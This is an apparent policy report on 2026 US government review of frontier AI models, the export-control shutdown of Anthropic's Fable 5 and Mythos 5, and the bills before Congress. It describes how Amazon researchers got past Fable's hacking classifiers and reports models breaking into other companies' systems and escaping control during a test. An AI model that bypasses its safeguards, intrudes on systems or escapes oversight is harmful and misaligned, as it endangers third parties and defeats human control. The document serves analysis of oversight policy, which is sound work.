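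The case for keeping the results of the process secret is much weaker. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Such figures would be useless to an attacker and would help settle whether the review is voluntary in practice.

### The autumn releases

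OpenAI began a phased rollout of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its own "critical" category for cyber capability, so it was an obvious candidate for review. Altman told Axios that the process wasn't mandatory, "but we of course did it". He also called the review productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, which relays the interview. There is no public record of how long officials had the model, what they found or whether they asked for changes.

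Even less is publicly known about the models that followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, by 26 November, when TheZvi's *AI #196* mentioned them. News coverage of these launches doesn't mention a government review, though one may still have taken place.

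The delays reported that autumn were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September over security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. No government refusal has become public since the framework took effect.

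The lack of announced refusals is weak evidence that none occurred, because neither side has much reason to announce one. A developer that expects an objection can also postpone its launch and present the delay as its own decision. Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-6.1, but launch reports would look much the same if it had.

### Does this amount to prior approval?

On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) described a new Senate bill that would require approval before an advanced model could be released. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, they wrote that the bill would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

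Others had made the same claim months earlier. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, citing the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. In its view, OpenAI agreed to the request about GPT-5.6 because it had just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline. The complaint isn't merely partisan, since the two think tanks come from different sides of American politics.

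The White House rejects the description. In July an official told CNBC that the government neither approves nor rejects releases and that companies decide their timing and scope, according to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. This is accurate as a statement of law, because the order disclaims any licensing requirement and a developer that ignored the scheme would face no penalty under it.

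It is much less convincing as a description of June and July. OpenAI wanted an open launch but gave it up when officials asked. It accepted their say over its customers and launched broadly after they agreed. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had received the government's go-ahead before wide release. For those models, the companies behaved as they would have under a licensing law.

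The claim is weaker for December. Astra went through a review, but no one has shown that OpenAI was waiting for consent, and there is no public account of a review for the later models. The evidence for what Transformer calls the "current approach" therefore comes mainly from two episodes in the summer, before the framework existed. It may be fairest to say that the government can make requests that developers are afraid to refuse. The consequences of refusing are unknown, because no company has publicly released a model over the administration's objection.

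This arrangement can be worse for a developer than a licensing law, which would normally set criteria and give a rejected company a formal decision to appeal. OpenAI received a request, and it's hard to see what it could have appealed.

### The accord of 29 September and its deadlines

After models broke into other companies' systems over the summer, the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

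The accord sets out how a company should supervise itself. Each signatory should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An outside auditor also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no common test method. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

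The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, was responsible for putting it into practice. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

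These dates make the accord easier to check. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January, journalists and members of Congress can ask why. But the accord is still not enforceable, because it creates no regulatory requirements and the White House statement set no penalty for missing a date. The published commitments also don't oblige a company to give the government a model, wait for a test result or show officials what the auditor found. If an auditor reported in January that a company's controls had failed, the company could still release its next model in February.

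## What happened when the government stopped a model after release?

The September accord left every release decision with the companies, but in June the Commerce Department had forced one of them to switch off two models three days after launch. It used export-control law, which Congress designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

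The government had helped to test those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break them over several weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking help, though the British institute had made some progress towards one in a short early test. Federal officials published nothing about their part, so outsiders don't know how long they tested or what they concluded. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and nobody objected.

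### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable's safeguards within days and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

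Accounts of that Friday differ. Officials told Politico, according to IAPP, that they turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both accounts could be true if officials spent hours pressing for a withdrawal without explaining the danger they saw.

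Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times based on a copy of the letter, says Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had blocked all users, including Americans.

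### Was the danger real?

Anthropic said that Amazon's technique essentially meant asking Fable to read code and fix any flaws in it, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. The company then tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

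Still, officials had good reasons to worry that Friday. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, and had justified releasing Fable by pointing to its safeguards. A credible report that someone had bypassed those safeguards undercut the argument for the release. The report came from a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and little obvious reason to exaggerate. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Politico report that officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the bypass. The public already had the model, so attackers could use it while officials studied the problem. Unlike a successful attack on a bank or hospital, a shutdown could be reversed.

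David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

A working bypass doesn't necessarily give an attacker anything new, which weakens the government's case. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. But that compares the models' full abilities, while Amazon's report concerned only the abilities that Fable's filters had failed to block. If Haiku could do the same things, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do. The government has published no comparison of its own. On the public evidence, officials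 had reason to demand a quick investigation and perhaps a short pause, but they haven't shown that the bypass justified a worldwide recall.

The bypass also doesn't explain well why the letter covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. An earlier dispute over those partners is a better explanation. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such links. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor, citing a single source, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked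 group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that Anthropic says nobody ever raised this with it.

Some people suspected that the export order was revenge for an earlier dispute. In late February and early March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In late August a federal judge found the measures against the company "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record supporting them "slim". Sacks denied that the dispute and the export order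 were connected, according to Fortune (2026), and no public document proves that they were. The August ruling also concerned a different decision by a different department. But a bad motive is hard to rule out because the government won't state its reasons for the export order.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls a technology by listing it in a published rule. The rule describes the item, gives it a classification number, and binds every company that makes it.

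An "is informed" letter works much faster. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement takes effect at once. The public gets no chance to comment, and the company's competitors can carry on as before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it publishes a broader rule. A letter suits these cases because a public notice would give the customer time to stock up.

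Lutnick's letter used the same tool on a very different scale. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the export regulations that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

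Mayer Brown accepted that the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter applied equally to a nurse in Toronto and a French engineer in San Francisco. The firm found no precedent for applying it so broadly. The order also fitted the stated danger badly, because if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the supposedly dangerous model while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access.

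Commerce had a more open option. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish them in a holding category that the regulations already provide, so that every developer would know when it needed a licence. The Biden administration had gone further and put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. As a result, the Trump administration had no existing listing to use when it wanted one a year later.

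### Is using a model remotely an "export"?

If an engineer in Berlin asks Fable a question, the model stays on a server in the United States, and only the question and the answer cross the Atlantic. The legality of the order depends largely on whether this means Anthropic has exported anything.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the model's weights the clearest case. Sending the engineer a copy would look very much like an export of technology, because she could then run the model herself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would apply to hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

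The case against treating mere access as an export rests on Commerce's own rules and past guidance. Under the regulations, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. For users abroad, BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, a step that would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had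 the power.

The government's best argument is based on the model's answers rather than on access to the model. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and tools for cyberattacks can be controlled items. If Fable writes the Berlin engineer a working attack, Anthropic has arguably sent her controlled technology, much as if an employee had emailed it. The government could then argue that a company that can't reliably filter out such answers must block all foreign users to avoid illegal exports. Partly for this reason, Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", though he adds that the case for a blanket ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build.

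Officials could also argue that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations don't treat releasing the machine-readable version of a program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation looks like the same kind of extraction.

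The argument from outputs could support a narrower order, such as one requiring a licence before foreign customers use a version of the model that writes attack code. It is much harder to apply to everyone who used the model for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The reporters add that the letter might conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as speech. Forecast International cautions that judges give the government a lot of room when it invokes national security.

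### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks stalled the next day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, for organisations the government had chosen, while the public still couldn't use Fable.

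Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. The decision followed a Commerce review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could learn very little from this about what it would have to do in the same position.

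Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the government's own specialists disagreed with the premise of the order, but CAISI hasn't published its findings.

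Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify it promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic described these commitments as a continuation of existing work plus some new proposals, but it's reasonable to suspect that it also made them partly to get Fable back.

### What a required evaluation might have settled

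A mandatory evaluation before launch might well have missed Amazon's bypass, as thousands of hours of voluntary testing apparently did. Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks, and no review can try everything that millions of users will try.

Officials could have used an evaluation to settle in advance how serious a bypass must be before the government steps in. They could have written in May, for example, that Fable's filters would sometimes leak, and that this was acceptable unless a leak gave users abilities they couldn't get from other public models. On 12 June they could then have run Amazon's prompts through Fable and a few of its competitors and compared the answers. They would still have had to make a judgement, but both sides would have been arguing about the same test. A formal review would also have obliged officials to raise any objection before the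 launch, including their worries about who was getting Mythos.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

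### Reasons, appeals and Congress

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but gave no reasons, so an applicant can't know what it has to prove. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court, so even a strong objection is harder to bring before a judge.

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable and arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no ruling on the export question has become public. The government could therefore send a similar letter with its legal theory still untested.

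On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked Lutnick for the legal basis, in a list of twelve questions with a deadline of 26 June. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) sets out the questions. The members asked whether he had skipped the public notice that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, what technical tests he had based the decision on, and whether other public models had the same ability. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and who would decide when access could resume. In August Senate Democrats were still asking for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

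### What customers lost, and what developers learned

Customers lost Fable for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's other models kept running, so many people could switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but this did little to help businesses that had built products around Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might be calling the suspended models, including any that had moved to the latest version automatically. Customers abroad also learned that Washington could cut off their access in an evening. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that they might decide not to rely on American AI in the long term.

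Anthropic had told officials about the launch and let them test the safeguards, but neither step kept the government from stopping the model. A company that discovers a bypass in its own model now has some reason to keep quiet, since a report could lead to a shutdown within a day and there is no published threshold for which reports will. It also has a reason to play down what its models can do. Anthropic had publicized the dangers of Mythos more than anyone, and officials then used Mythos as the bar for deciding which models were a threat.

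On the other hand, hiding a flaw is risky when outsiders can find it too, as Amazon did in two days. A developer that expects this does better to report the flaw first, with a fix ready, especially if it believes the unnamed source who told Axios that a fix or a pause would have spared Anthropic the order. This reasoning is much weaker for a model still used only inside the company than for a public one, because outsiders can't discover what the developer doesn't report.

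## How would the bills before Congress make review compulsory?

Several bills would give the government explicit power over AI models, so it would no longer have to rely on export law, as Commerce did with Fable. They differ most on whether anyone must examine a model before its release. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

We can compare the bills by applying each one to the company with the 1 June release date, assuming the bill has passed and its rules are in force. The company's model took more than 10^26 operations to train and is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Its engineers want to start using the model for real work on 1 March. The company earns $20 billion a year and spends heavily on AI, so no bill exempts it for being small.

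### Compulsory testing by the government

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary 30-day scheme of June 2026 compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the June order covers only hacking.

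The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. To be sure of launching on 1 June, a company would have to hand over its model by 2 April. If the NSA recommended blocking a certain kind of hacking request, the company would generally have to build that filter before release. Although the bill calls these "recommendations", one that a company can't carry out is close to a refusal. If the NSA misses its deadline, the company may release the model.

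A substantial modification would require a second review. But the duty applies to release, so the engineers could apparently start work on 1 March with a model that no official had seen.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about weapons, since a tester without a clearance can't compare a model's answers with classified information. The choice of the NSA as reviewer is more debatable. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it would have its own uses for a model that finds unknown software flaws, and might sometimes have reason not to tell the developer what it found.

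An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department test models. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the department's testing programme and supply what it asked for, including code and weights. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

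This bill has no pass mark, so our company could do terribly on every test and still release on 1 June, as long as it had cooperated. The department would use the results to write a plan for Congress. The text on congress.wiki requires that plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and to cover listed behaviours such as scheming and self-replication. Collecting evidence before setting a standard makes sense when the measurements are as immature as NIST admits, but it means that a model with alarming results during the trial period would still go on sale.

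### Approval, and evaluators inside the company

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. The bill would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to assess developers and their models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system.

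Under a licensing law, a company that has no approval on 31 May can't launch its model, even if the only reason is that officials haven't acted, unless the law has an expiry rule that allows the release. Under the June order and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company can release the model if officials do nothing.

MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports the case Schiff made in October. He sees "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind those that don't. A licence helps with the collective action problem among American companies, since they would all have to wait, but it does less about a foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad.

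The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest, placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the recent bills. Its House sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and the Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and had released a discussion draft by 4 December.

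For our company, the first important date is then 1 March. Evaluators would have to test the model before the engineers could use it for real work. This matters because the models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 did so before their release, so a review shortly before public launch would have come too late. The SAFE draft would have put government staff on site, but even it might not cover every such case, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test, and a test may not count as a deployment.

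Two other parts of the draft go beyond reviewing single models. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a hospital could sue the developer of a model that broke into its network.

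Most of this would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, evaluators might not start work until September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but until evaluators started work, the Secretary would depend on voluntary testing, press reports and the companies to learn of an emergency.

### The FRONTIER Act

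The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published as a discussion draft on 4 June. The 269-page draft covered subjects from frontier models to the workforce. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its provisions on frontier models, which include published safety frameworks, a form of third-party audit and protection for whistleblowers. A commentary by LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support a bill after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do.

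The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and the draft would have had to go through as many as eight committees, so its authors broke it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

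The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three groups, and each group after the first takes on the duties of the one before.

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
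- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports on it at least every six months.

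Our company belongs to the third group but can still release on 1 June without asking anyone. Like California's law, the bill lets it publish the model report "concurrently" with the launch. The verifier works to its own schedule and judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines that level by weighing a model's expected benefits against the risk. The analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart".

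Some of the bill's requirements are stricter than those in the state laws. The verifier reviews internal use of models as well as released models. It sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't negotiate over a draft that officials haven't seen. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has a week to say whether the response is enough. The bill sets no fine for a company that answers on time but declines to act, although later regulations might. If the refusal is dangerous, the government's remedy is the emergency order.

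Trahan's later revision keeps the Commerce regulator, the independent verifiers and the power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it has no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three main bills. The biggest known change is that it leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have overridden some of them. Obernolte, the July text's Republican sponsor, is not formally on the revision, though Trahan says she is still talking to him.

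### How an emergency order would run

Section 8 of the July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

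Here is how an order against our company might go.

1. On 20 May the verifier concludes that the model could soon help attackers cause such an incident in hospitals. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.
2. On 25 May the Secretary serves a provisional order that suspends the launch. A preliminary determination is enough, and the department doesn't have to finish a technical assessment first. The Secretary must normally give the company notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time.
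3. By 28 May Congress gets a copy of the order.
4. The company has until 4 June to request an expedited hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 4 July to decide. An officer whom the Secretary appoints can run the hearing, but the department must show the company its evidence and bears the burden of proof.
5. The provisional order lapses on 9 July at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary has to issue a final order before then, with written findings.
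6. A final order issued on 6 July lasts until 4 October. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that point.

If the company launches the model despite the order, it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order can go to prison for up to ten years. Retraining the model doesn't avoid the order, which normally also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

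The company can challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. For any other challenge, it has to wait for a final order, which it can contest in the federal district court in Washington. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, there is never a final order, so no judge considers whether the shutdown was justified. The duty to publish also applies only to final orders, renewals and rescissions. Anthropic's models were under export controls from 12 to 30 June, which would fit well within the 45 days.

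Even so, Anthropic would have been much better off under this procedure than it was in June. In a provisional order, the Secretary would have to describe what creates the risk, state what would get the order lifted, and identify a fix if there is one. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

Amazon's finding probably would not have met the standard, since a handful of minor, known vulnerabilities is far less serious than a billion-dollar incident. But the bill's wording would have weakened Anthropic's main defence, which was that eight other models could do the same thing. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, so rival chatbots don't count. Anthropic could still have argued from another clause, which covers help with a cyber weapon only if that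 help "is not publicly available". The drafters may not have intended the two clauses to conflict.

The bill is also meant to prevent a repeat of June. It would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop a restriction imposed on that ground in any other way. But this protection depends on the government's reason for the restriction. Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, and its legal basis concerned foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could send a similar letter and say that it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a court would then have to decide what the real ground was.

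### Anthropic's draft, and other proposals

Anthropic wrote a bill, the AEGIS Act, under which only a federal judge could halt a model. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

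If an evaluator finishes on 20 May, Commerce may not hear until 23 May, which leaves it nine days to persuade a judge before our company launches. Courts can act within hours when they have to, but proving the case would be harder. Government lawyers would have to show that an unreleased product will probably cause a disaster of a given size, using test results that the judge may find very hard to assess.

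Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and said it would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That is true if one counts the export-control letter, which worked in an evening, as an existing legal power. If the letter was unlawful, the government never had that power, so the draft would not take it away. Anthropic also had good reason to want a judge involved, because it had spent much of the year fighting government orders that it considered baseless.

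The company defended the draft as "sensible policies", but by 20 October it had promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November Dario Amodei published a blog post with an outline that looks much more like the SAFE draft. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes risk assessments before training and internal deployment, independent tests with government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access". It also suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The company had clearly changed its position, although a blog post commits it to less than a bill would.

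Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader framework. It would make companies legally responsible for mitigating harms from their models, according to *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026). It is unsettled how far the framework would require review before release.

Other members of Congress have proposed measures other than release review. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their most advanced systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or termination. A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safeguards in place. Pramila Jayapal,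 a Washington Democrat, has published a framework under which large AI companies would need a charter from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Jayapal had not introduced the framework as a bill.

In the table, a dash marks a point that remains unconfirmed.

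| Proposal | Trigger | Reviewer | Stage | Standard of judgment | Who can block | Penalties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Covered foundation models | NSA | Before release and after substantial modifications | Danger from cyber, chemical, biological or radiological abilities | Government, if the developer doesn't adopt NSA recommendations | – | – |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Licensed verifiers, under a Commerce regulator | Before release | – | The approving authority | – | – |
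| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external deployment | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties; liability to third parties | Emergency orders almost at once; most other duties after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties by revenue and AI spending | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | On a regular schedule, not tied to a release | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Emergency power on enactment; frameworks and audits within a year; verifiers within a year of the first licence |
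| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | – | Licensed verifiers | – | No binding federal safety standards | Government | – | – |
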